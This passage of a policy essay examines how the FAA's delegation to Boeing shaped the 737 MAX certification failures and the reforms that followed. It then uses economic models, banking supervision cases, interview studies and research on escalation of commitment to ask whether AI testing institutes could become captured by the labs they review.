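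The whistleblower, who had been an FAA safety inspector, also ran an informal trial, encouraged by officials in the Aircraft Evaluation Group. It used three randomly selected crews who were training in a simulator of the previous 737, which had no MCAS. The inspector gave each crew a fault that made the stabiliser move by itself. They took 7, 9 and 11 seconds to identify the problem and 49, 53 and 62 seconds to correct it, and all three recovered the aircraft. This sample was also tiny, but crews in routine training are more like the pilots the assumption was meant to describe than test pilots are.

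Some accounts confuse the two exercises. DW's *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized* (2020) says Boeing representatives were at the three-crew trial, but the Senate staff did not say this. In their summary, the staff attributed reactions up to four times as long as Boeing assumed to the three-crew trial, but only the official test produced a reaction that long.

The staff also gave conflicting dates for the official test. One passage puts it in July 2019, citing an email that the whistleblower sent on 7 August 2019. That date fits the evidence, is about four months after the second crash, and also appears in the Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max*. Another passage puts the test over a year after the second crash, which would mean March 2020 or later, and the South China Morning Post also placed it in 2020. The later date can't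 be right, because the August 2019 email reported the results of the three-crew trial, which came after the official test.

The FAA responded that the Senate report contained "a number of unsubstantiated allegations". Some allegations were unsubstantiated, including the one about the training level, but the Senate staff considered the account of the simulator test corroborated. The FAA also said it was confident that design changes had dealt with the safety problems behind the crashes. Boeing said it took the findings seriously.

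Air Freight News noted that it is unclear how much the test influenced the FAA's decision to let the MAX fly again. Scores of test pilots and airline crew members flew simulations of the revised systems in 2020 before the approval, and the FAA has also started to assume slower pilot reactions. So the alleged coaching probably did little lasting damage. But if it happened, it is a clear example of a reviewer being too close to the developer, because the FAA ran the test with its own pilots and still let the developer prompt them.

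### The defence of delegation

The special committee, which reported in January 2020, found delegation "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling it. Its main argument was that without delegation, or many more government engineers, a backlog would hold back new technology, including technology that makes flying safer. The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff, while some 7,500 people outside the agency were authorised to act for it. The committee also argued that engineers who leave industry for the FAA can lose touch with the latest developments.

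The committee rejected the term "self-certification" because unit members legally act for the FAA and companies must protect them from commercial pressure. It noted that US airline deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but it does not show that delegation made flying safer, since the FAA delegated work throughout the period and much else improved.

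On MCAS, the committee stressed that the FAA had handed over certification of the flight controls only after several years of design review. This is less reassuring than it sounds because most of that review covered a milder version of MCAS, which Boeing redesigned a year before certification.

The committee also had limited means to judge whether Boeing had hidden anything. It described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and its instructions excluded a technical evaluation of the assumptions. MarketBeat (2020) reported that Boeing's emails were also outside the committee's remit. In a letter published as *Cantwell to Chao* (2020), Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the report "falls short".

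The special committee's general defence of delegation is still reasonable, and JATR partly agreed, since it thought that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently engaged. But the special committee found that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately, whereas JATR thought the FAA had not been involved enough. JATR's view is more convincing, because its members spent two weeks going through Boeing's certification documents and could say what was missing from them.

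### Agreement, delegation and concealment

Early agreement doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the MCAS failure. If the FAA had refused to agree to anything until Boeing had finished the aircraft, it would probably still have assumed that pilots respond within four seconds, because that figure came from its own guidance. Waiting also wouldn't have made Boeing update its safety assessment or disclose the ten-second result.

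Early agreement caused some of the problems. The FAA agreed to a weak process for catching design errors and dropped its question about cumulative changes. The four-second assumption is harder to blame on early agreement, because the FAA and Boeing inherited it and never negotiated it. But they were wrong to keep relying on it without saying what evidence or design change would make them reconsider.

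Delegation explains more of the failure than early agreement does. The FAA had delegated the MCAS safety documents to Boeing's unit, so its own engineers were not in a position to notice that the analysis had stopped at Revision C. The FAA also depended on unit members to report bad news such as the ten-second result.

The FAA did not know about that result because Boeing concealed it, and the decision to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system was also concealment. But the rules made concealment easy because, as the special committee confirmed, they did not require manufacturers to tell the FAA their design assumptions. Courthouse News reported that the House investigators called Boeing's silence about the test "inexcusable" and argued for making disclosure compulsory.

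A better early agreement could have helped by listing the four-second assumption in the certification plan and requiring Boeing to report any result that contradicted it. Boeing would then have had to tell the FAA about the 2012 test or break a written commitment.

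## What changed in aircraft certification after the crashes

In December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required manufacturers to disclose much of what Boeing had kept from the FAA. Congress kept the ODA programme, whose unit members still work for the manufacturer or its suppliers, but tried to fix specific faults that the investigations had found.

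Congress also reversed one of its own recent decisions. A law enacted on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, had required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's ODA manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit. The 2020 Act deleted this requirement, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the Act also repealed performance targets meant to speed up certification.

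### How the Act tries to repair delegation

Boeing can no longer choose the members of its design unit by itself. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve or reject each new member within 30 days, and the U.S. Code forbids it to delegate this decision to the company. The FAA may let a candidate start work while it decides, but if it then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made on the agency's behalf. It can withdraw its approval at any time, and no court can review that decision. This restores some of the fear of dismissal that a former Boeing safety engineer thought had disappeared with the older system. But the FAA's criteria mostly cover expertise and past conduct, which are weak evidence of how someone will respond to pressure from a manager to sign.

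The disclosure duty is aimed at what happened with MCAS, and it applies even where the FAA has delegated the work. Under the U.S. Code, an airliner manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command and explain how that system can fail. The manufacturer must also submit a safety assessment of the system, report any discovery or design change that would materially alter what it has submitted, and describe the system in the pilots' manual. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report the low-speed redesign of MCAS and include the system in the manual.

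The 2012 simulator result is a slightly harder case. The Act covers failures that the manufacturer "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic, and Boeing might have argued that one test pilot's opinion was not the company's conclusion. But Boeing would probably have had to disclose the result anyway, as new information that undermined its safety assessment.

A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, much less than a simulator-training requirement could have cost Boeing on the Southwest order. The FAA's power to refuse or revoke a certificate is probably a better deterrent.

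The penalty for pressuring unit members is much weaker. The Act forbids supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with unit members' work for the FAA. When the Department of Transportation (2021) set out the new fines, it placed interference under an existing general penalty, then capped at $1,548 for an individual. For violations since 30 December 2024, the caps are $1,875 for that general penalty and $1,212,278 for withholding safety-critical information, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inflation adjustments of civil monetary penalties*. The FAA can still take separate action against the company.

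The U.S. Code also defines interference narrowly, as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or as other duties that conflict with the unit member's work for the FAA. A disappointing pay rise would be hard to classify as either. Unit members must report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and then reports to the FAA, so the FAA may first hear of a complaint through the company's account of it.

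Neither Boeing nor the FAA may now stop unit members from talking to the FAA's specialists, so members can also bypass Boeing's managers and advisers. The FAA must also assign advisers to the unit members who make findings at the largest manufacturers. These changes should help a worried unit member who wants a second opinion, but they would help less if the member had accepted a colleague's reassurances, as seems to have happened after the 2016 test flight.

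Other provisions deal with faults outside the ODA. Elias notes that a manufacturer amending an airliner's certificate must now support its assumptions about pilots' response times with test data or other technical validation. The FAA may not delegate system safety assessments until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour on which they rely. Manufacturers may no longer offer discounts tied to pilot training, like the one Boeing promised Southwest.

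The Act also lets FAA specialists appeal when managers overrule them in a certification dispute in which they are directly involved. Senior officials who hear privately from the manufacturer during the appeal must disclose it. But the appeal goes to the FAA's head of aviation safety and can go no higher than its administrator, so a specialist who believes that senior managers are too close to Boeing has to persuade other senior managers.

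### What the expert panel found in 2024

Congress also wanted outsiders to check whether Boeing could be trusted with delegated work. The Act gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel, but the panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late. The Act required 24 members, from groups including NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other companies with ODAs. At least 18 had to endorse each recommendation, so a few critics could not have passed one alone.

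The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit's management had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, and the panel thought this affected how well unit members could do their job. Some unit members also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who spoke up.

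This is good evidence that unit members remained financially dependent, though it doesn't show how often Boeing punished anyone. Boeing may also not have known whether its reforms were working. The Air Current quotes the panel as saying that the company "did not produce quantifiable measures" of its performance. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in a short statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

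### Slow answers to complaints of pressure

The rules on interference only help if someone acts on reports of it. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, suggests that the FAA was often too slow to do so. Auditors looked at 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed on to the FAA. The agency had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average.

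Boeing caused some of the delay. It used to take almost six months to notify the FAA of an allegation. It cut this to seven days after updating its ODA manual in June 2023, but it kept leaving out details that the FAA needed and then had to request in writing. The FAA also added another layer of review in September 2023, which extended its own time limit from 30 days to 75. A unit member who complains and hears nothing for a year may well decide not to complain again.

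The auditors found a worse lapse in how the FAA considered returning authority to Boeing. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA had taken over issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In August 2023, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors to let Boeing's unit members issue them again. The managers who supported the request didn't know about the open investigations into undue pressure, even though other managers had said that unit members were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, just before delivery.

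The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. The inspector general's regression on that official's data showed the average number of problems per 737 inspection rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more problems per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. This doesn't support the official's claim, although the rise may reflect inspectors getting better at finding faults rather than a decline in quality. The FAA said it had criteria for returning authority to Boeing, but could not produce them when the auditors asked.

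A panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request. A photograph taken at Boeing's factory showed the plug closed without retaining bolts in three visible places. Boeing had delivered the aircraft in October 2023, when only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so the FAA must have certified it. Even an inspector who is independent of Boeing can miss a fault that mechanics covered earlier in production.

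### The three-year renewal

In May 2022 the FAA extended Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years instead of the usual five. Ian Won, the manager of the FAA's Boeing oversight office, wrote that the agency would review interference, independence, corrective actions, updates to the ODA manual, self-audits and Boeing's safety management system. He expected "verification and confirmation of effective implementation" before the next renewal.

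These criteria listed subjects without setting a standard for passing, so it would be hard to show that Boeing had failed them. In an April 2025 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the FAA to explain whether and how Boeing had met them (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The FAA renewed the ODA the next month, again for three years. In later public statements, the FAA mentioned the renewal but not how Boeing did on Won's criteria. The short renewal period suggests the FAA still had reservations, although it may only have wanted to keep Boeing under closer review.

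### Taking turns at the final inspection

On 29 September 2025, the FAA began allowing Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The inspector general had recommended specific, measurable criteria for returning this authority, and the FAA had promised to set them by 30 September, the day after the arrangement started. The FAA cited a thorough review of production quality in its announcement but did not list any criteria.

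In July 2026 the FAA reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). It gave Boeing back the authority to issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July.

Comparing the two sets of inspectors was a better test than simply returning the authority and watching what happened. Both sets worked in the same months and on the same aircraft types, so a general improvement in Boeing's factories would have affected the results of both. If Boeing's unit members had routinely approved aircraft with obvious defects, the FAA would have had a reasonable chance of noticing a difference.

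The value of the comparison depends on what the FAA counted as "findings", which its announcement doesn't explain. If findings are defects that each side's inspectors recorded, similar numbers suggest that Boeing's inspectors were about as thorough as the FAA's. If they are defects that the FAA found through its own monitoring of production, similar numbers mostly show that the factory performed about as well in Boeing's weeks as in the FAA's.

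The FAA also didn't assign aircraft at random. Boeing knew which weeks were the FAA's and could have held back a troublesome aircraft for a few days, though there is no public evidence that it did. Everyone presumably knew that the FAA was watching and that full authority might depend on the result, so unit members may have faced less pressure during those months than they will now. In a stronger test, FAA inspectors would have rechecked a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had passed, without telling Boeing in advance which ones.

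Rare faults are another problem because they might not have come up in Boeing's weeks at all. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) gives a recent 737 MAX production rate of 42 aircraft a month. At that rate, Boeing's weeks would have covered at most about 170 aircraft in eight months. Suppose one aircraft in 500 has a fault as serious as missing door-plug bolts, and Boeing's unit members would miss it every time. The chance that no such aircraft came up in their weeks is still $0.998^{170}$, or about 71%.

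Even a perfect version of this experiment would provide little evidence about the failure that caused the crashes. The final inspection checks whether an aircraft matches its approved design, which included MCAS. Unit members also face a different kind of decision when they find a loose fitting than when they must tell colleagues that a safety assessment rests on a bad assumption.

The FAA has a sensible reason to give up the final inspection. Its inspectors can then spend more time watching critical assembly work, where they may be more useful, as the door plug failure showed.

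### Which design work the FAA now does itself

The approval of the 737 MAX-7, another version of the aircraft, is more relevant to design. In August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) added it to the MAX's certificate. The agency said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors, crew alerting and other novel, complex or safety-critical areas. For the original MAX, it had delegated the safety documents for MCAS to Boeing.

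The FAA also required Boeing to change the MAX-7's flight-control software and crew alerts, and to redesign the engine anti-ice system so that the engine inlet wouldn't overheat and possibly weaken the structure around it. So the FAA was willing to hold up approval until Boeing changed the design. But "significant work" may not mean all of the work, and directly reviewing an analysis can mean anything from redoing the calculations to reading a summary. The FAA's statement doesn't give the share of tasks it delegated, so readers can't compare it with the 87% on the original MAX.

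### Unfinished work

In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, in the United States and abroad. Focal News reports that the door-plug accident partly prompted the audit and that the inspector general's office last audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers in 2008. The FAA said it would cooperate fully. The audit may show whether FAA inspectors are using the time they have gained well, but it is mainly about production and seems unlikely to settle whether design unit members are independent enough.

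Two of the 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation OIG made in 2021 were also still open in June 2026. In one, the OIG asked the FAA to update its rule on changed aircraft, under which Boeing certified the MAX, to deal with new technology in older designs. In the other, the OIG asked for better procedures in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. These would include formal records of what the group approves.

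## How reviewers come to depend on the developers they review

Reviewers who work with a developer every day can lose some of their independence without threats or bribes. The developer largely decides what they learn about the product and how that information is presented. It can also stop cooperating, which is a serious problem for reviewers with no legal power to require cooperation. After months of joint work, reviewers may also come to see the product as the developer's engineers do, and want those engineers' respect. The 2020 Act mostly deals with pressure that is easier to recognise, such as a threat from a supervisor.

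Economists have mostly studied a simpler problem, in which an official knowingly hides bad news in return for favours. Their work gives a rough idea of how strong that temptation can be, and helps separate the problems that better incentives could solve from those they couldn't.

### The price of an honest report

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 1991) builds on a 1986 model by Tirole. It describes a monopoly, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that relies on the agency for information. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low. The agency sometimes obtains proof of the firm's costs and sometimes learns nothing. Because a finding requires proof, the agency cannot invent one, but it can hide one by telling Congress that it found nothing. Hiding a finding benefits a low-cost firm, because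 an uninformed Congress pays it more than it needs.

Congress cannot tell whether an agency found nothing or hid what it found. The public has much the same problem when a testing institute reports no serious flaw in an AI model.

Suppose an honest report would cost the firm an amount $L$. The firm would spend up to $L$ on favours to prevent it, but the official wouldn't receive the full value. Laffont and Tirole assume that each dollar of benefit to the official costs the firm $1 + \lambda$ dollars. The extra cost $\lambda$ covers such things as the risk of prosecution and the fact that officials would rather have cash than an expensive dinner. A dollar of the firm's spending is therefore worth only $k = 1/(1+\lambda)$ to the official. If $w$ is what the official gains by reporting the flaw instead of hiding it, honesty pays when

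$$w \geq kL.$$

If a report would delay a launch and cost the developer $50 million, and $k$ is 0.01, then $w$ must be at least $0.01 \times 50{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000$ dollars.

No public body on civil-service pay can offer $500,000 for one finding. CAISI's entire annual budget of $10 million would cover twenty such rewards. Punishing officials who conceal findings could partly replace a reward, but only if concealment is likely to be discovered. If it were discovered one time in ten, an official would have to face a penalty worth $5 million, probably more than most civil servants earn in a career, for the expected loss to reach $500,000.

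Most officials presumably report what they find without a bonus. The model represents this with a low $k$, because officials who care about public service get little satisfaction from a favour that betrays it. If $k$ is 0.0001, $w$ need only be $5,000, which ordinary hopes of promotion could match. So a public body depends mainly on keeping $k$ low. Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon, and listed other favours: the prospect of a job in the industry, personal relationships, an industry that doesn't criticise the agency in public, and help from elected officials with influence over the agency. Daily cooperation makes some of these easier to provide, so it may gradually raise $k$.

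Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce $L$. In their model, Congress gives firms weaker incentives to cut costs when it is uninformed, which leaves less hidden profit to protect but makes production less efficient. A safety reviewer may have a cheaper option: finding flaws early, when they cost less to fix. Suppose joint planning cuts $L$ from $50 million to $5 million, but the closer relationship raises $k$ from 0.01 to 0.05. The necessary reward then falls from $500,000 to $250,000. If $k$ rises to 0.2 instead, the reward rises to $1 million, twice the original amount. These figures are invented, but they show that early cooperation could make honest reporting either easier or harder in this model.

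Pressure from other groups can add to the developer's instead of cancelling it out. Laffont and Tirole included environmentalists who suffer from the firm's pollution in their model. The environmentalists wanted the agency to hide proof that costs were high, because an uninformed Congress would order less production and so less pollution. The firm wanted the agency to hide proof that costs were low. Congress therefore had to reward the agency for honesty in both situations. Outside groups were more useful as watchdogs who brought in their own information.

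### What the model leaves out

The inequality applies to an official who has recognised a flaw and is deciding whether to report it. Laffont and Tirole also treat the agency's chance of discovering the truth as fixed, and suggest it can be thought of as depending on the agency's budget. In practice a developer can lower that chance by choosing what to show. Even a very large reward won't get a reviewer to report a flaw if they never received the test log, or if they read it and sincerely accepted the developer's explanation.

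Large rewards could also do harm. The theoretical model assumes that evidence is beyond dispute, but in a real test somebody must judge whether an AI's answer was dangerous, and a tester with $500,000 at stake would be tempted to exaggerate the danger.

Unintended influence may well be the more common problem. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator, accepts that capture can happen without corruption. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak writes that the usual theories treat regulators as rational people who pursue either their own material interest or the policies they believe in. He proposes a third possibility, that regulators are open to influences that don't work through reason, and that industries can use these to get the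 same results as capture.

### Too little information, or too much

The developer's control over information is the easiest of these influences to see. For example, Boeing did not disclose its ten-second simulator result. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who observed that an agency acting in good faith may depend on a company's information and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically".

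*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, often the dominant companies. The paper presents this as a reason to be wary of new regulation. But a government that doesn't regulate still has to learn about AI from someone, so the problem would remain.

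A developer can also disclose too much. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blamed Congress and the courts for failing to make anyone filter the information that reaches US agencies. Agencies must consider everything that participants submit, so participants have reason to send more than necessary. Some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to make decisions more open, but Wagner argued that they encourage participants to overwhelm agencies with complex material until only the best-informed insiders can follow what is being decided.

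Suppose a lab sends an institute 10,000 pages of test logs a week before a decision. Three reviewers who each read 40 pages an hour for 40 hours will get through 4,800 pages. They will probably rely on the lab's summary for the rest, even though the lab can truthfully say it disclosed everything. AI models can help read the logs, but someone must still decide what to look for.

This version of the problem should be easier for a testing institute than for the agencies Wagner studied. An institute that isn't writing regulations has no general duty to consider every submission, so it can set a page limit, or ask for the raw data in a fixed format and choose its own sample. Withheld information is a harder problem because the institute may not know what to ask for.

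### When the developer can walk away

The danger to a reviewer who works by invitation is greater than the model implies. In the model, favours cost the developer money, so it never spends more than $L$ to hide a flaw. But a lab may lose very little by refusing to share its next AI model, so it could credibly threaten to refuse even over a minor finding. It may not need to make the threat, since both sides know that access is voluntary. A lab that values the testing or fears the government's reaction does lose something by refusing, which gives the institute some leverage.

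Officials who care about safety may be especially vulnerable to this dependence. Someone who has helped to fix faults in four models may soften the report on the fifth, hoping the lab will let them test the sixth. The official gains nothing personally and might even be right, because a blunt report could leave later models untested. But if this happens often, labs learn that the institute will give way, and readers lose confidence in its favourable reports because they can't tell which ones officials softened.

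Direct evidence of this dependence is hard to find, because reviewers have every reason not to disclose it. University research offers a loose parallel. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues), experts said that academics often depend on AI companies for the computing power to study large models. One said that this could produce research useful to whoever owns the computers instead of "purely exploratory research". This concerns which questions researchers ask, and doesn't show that anyone hid an answer. A similar shift at a testing institute would be hard to notice, because every test it ran could be sound even if it never ran the inconvenient ones.

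### Bank supervisors and cultural capture

Most evidence about reviewers' outlook comes from banking. In 2009, after the financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley hired David Beim, a former Columbia Business School professor, to examine how it supervised banks. Its supervisors have continuing contact with the banks, through examination teams for individual banks. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reported that Beim found the New York Fed discouraged independent thinking and was "surprisingly bland in enforcing its rules against big banks", and that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down".

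If employees suffer for raising a problem, as in that last finding, $w$ is negative and they have a reason to keep quiet even when the bank offers them nothing. The finding also resembles the FAA cases in which managers overruled their own specialists, because in both places reviewers who had remained independent could still lose the argument inside their own institution.

This criticism is more credible because the New York Fed commissioned it and had no obvious reason to want an unflattering answer. But it was one consultant's assessment, made just after a crisis, when past deference looked especially bad. It also doesn't show that daily contact with banks caused the deference. Testing that would mean comparing these supervisors with others who had less contact with banks.

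Identifying the problem doesn't seem to have fixed it. Hockett (2014), a financial regulation specialist who had worked with the New York Fed's legal department, told the Senate about press reports that the New York Fed had fallen short in carrying out experts' recommendations. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*, one speaker said "troubling reports" from former employees suggested a return to business as usual. In 2011, a Fed official had assured the subcommittee that supervisors forcefully raised significant concerns with banks' senior managers.

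Kwak asked why the decisions of a wider group of financial regulators so often favoured the industry. In 2003, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed two rules that would let federal law override more state banking laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the rules, but the agency kept its position on the central issue.

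A decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission is closer to the co-design of an assurance plan. The Commission let major investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, which gave them more freedom to borrow. In exchange, the Commission gained new oversight powers, which it barely used. A testing institute could make the same mistake if it accepted a lab's own evaluation methods in return for access that it had too few staff to use.

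Kwak argues that financial firms persuaded regulators that deregulation served the public, and that social influences helped their arguments succeed. Regulators may be more receptive to people they see as similar to themselves, know personally or look up to. Kwak draws on an account by Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority and said regulators tended to solve problems together with a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules. Solving problems together is also much of the appeal of early joint work on safety.

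Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, is careful about how much cultural capture explains. A bad outcome doesn't prove that a policy was bad, and at the time there were plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Kwak admits that the hard part is distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology. Some of the regulators' behaviour also had simpler explanations. Kwak describes the Office of Thrift Supervision as apparently trying to attract fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation, which looks more like financial dependence than admiration.

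Following reviewers over time could show whether ideology or contact with developers explains their leniency. If ideology explains it, reviewers should be lenient from the start, and their leniency should not vary much between firms. If contact explains it, they should become more lenient the longer they work with one firm, and stricter when they move to another. An institute could check for these changes by having newcomers regrade some old test results without seeing the original grades.

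### What 17 interviews found about AI policy

Wei and colleagues carried out the most relevant study of these influences in AI. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, including one group interview, with AI policy experts. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and the rest were with people from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three of these people worked in EU civil society and one in a UK think tank. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

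The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which risks, standards and measurements policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Industry money and computing power shape research |
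| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to technical expertise or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events and personal ties influence coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money, or benefits such as invitations to speak |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send more material than officials can assess |
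| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay or disrupt the work of official bodies |

Agenda-setting is the channel most relevant to co-design. One expert complained that companies choose measurements that are poor stand-ins for the harms people care about. Another said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. A reviewer who agrees to a lab's choice of measurement before testing starts could be in the same position. Wei and colleagues don't think agenda-setting is always harmful, and a lab may propose a measurement because it is the best available.

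The low count for information overload suggests that, in early 2024, experts worried much more about AI companies withholding information than about receiving too much of it. For example, OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. This may change as labs produce longer safety documents.

Most interviewees didn't believe companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, which was central to Stigler's theory.

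The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any decision. Showing interviewees a list probably prompted some of their answers. The sample wasn't random, and some interviewees worked for groups that compete with companies for policymakers' attention, so they may have overestimated the companies' influence. The interviewees also disagreed about what AI regulation should achieve, naming 14 goals, although preventing harm came up in 15 interviews. Wei and colleagues left bribes and private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant in the United States, so the study provides little evidence about whether a lab might threaten to withdraw access.

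No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak thought financial regulators had with banks. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so there were few regulators to observe. People who have absorbed an industry's outlook may also not realize they have. The interviews came closest to discussing today's testing institutes when one expert described private auditors of AI systems attending and speaking at some of the same policy events as the companies. The expert thought that "a bit of indirect influence" was happening there.

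## Why reviewers defend plans they helped write

A reviewer who helped write a plan can find it hard to reject, even after resisting all of the developer's attempts to win favour. Suppose a reviewer agrees in March that a lab may release a model if the model solves no more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, then learns in September that the tasks are a poor measure of hacking ability. Rejecting the test would mean admitting that the March decision was a mistake, which is hard for a reviewer who feels responsible for it. A colleague who takes over the file should feel little of that responsibility.

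Anchoring, the tendency to judge later information against whatever figure came first, could affect the colleague too. The new reviewer might tighten the pass mark to 15% when someone who had never heard of the 20% would have chosen 5%. Even a reviewer with no attachment to the plan also has reasons to keep it, because reversing a stated position causes problems for the institute. The lab may complain that it can't plan around an institute that changes its mind, and outsiders may wonder what else the institute got wrong.

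### Felt responsibility for an earlier choice

The best-known evidence comes from *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. He had 240 University of Illinois students play a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. Staw then showed them five years of results that made the choice look either good or bad, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the chosen division the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Staw argued that people put more into a failing choice to justify having made it.

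Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 online participants and found a different pattern. On average, participants gave the previously chosen division these shares of the $20 million:

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| The division then did well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
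| The division then did badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

Participants gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves, and the effect (0.41 standard deviations) was close to Staw's 0.49. But there was no evidence that the effect was stronger for failing divisions. Participants cut funding when results were bad, whoever had chosen the division. A failing division is the case most like a reviewer's faulty test, and participants gave it $1.42 million more when they had chosen it themselves.

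Some of that gap may not come from self-justification. People who chose a division presumably had reasons to favor it, while many of the others inherited a choice they would not have made. A reviewer who agreed to a pass mark also had reasons for it, and a colleague who reads those reasons in the file may find them just as convincing.

Another replication, by Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021), found no effect of responsibility. Its 365 Polish-speaking participants gave about the same amount whether or not they had made the first choice. The researchers left out one step of Staw's procedure, in which students who made the first choice briefly justified it, because they thought it would confuse the results. If writing down reasons creates the attachment, reviewers are more exposed than these participants were, because reviewers write down reasons as part of their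 job. But the two replications also differed in language and recruitment, so the missing step may not explain the different results.

The wider literature is also mixed. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more after spending more time or money. That suggests a reviewer would find a plan harder to abandon after six months of meetings than after one month. However, a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers tend not to publish null results, and this one predates both replications above. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed attempt to replicate Staw's study (the Polish one) and one with mixed results.

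Rating employees is closer to a reviewer's work than investing is, because the rater has to judge how well someone performed. In a 1988 field study, F. David Schoorman found that supervisors who had taken part in a hiring decision and agreed with it later gave the employee better ratings, while those who had opposed it gave worse ones. Both groups might have been right about the candidates, though. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà addressed this in a laboratory study, *Hiring and escalation bias in subjective performance evaluations*, where managers rated people they had hired, people they had declined to hire but got anyway, and people assigned to them. The managers' ratings showed escalation bias in all three versions of the experiment.

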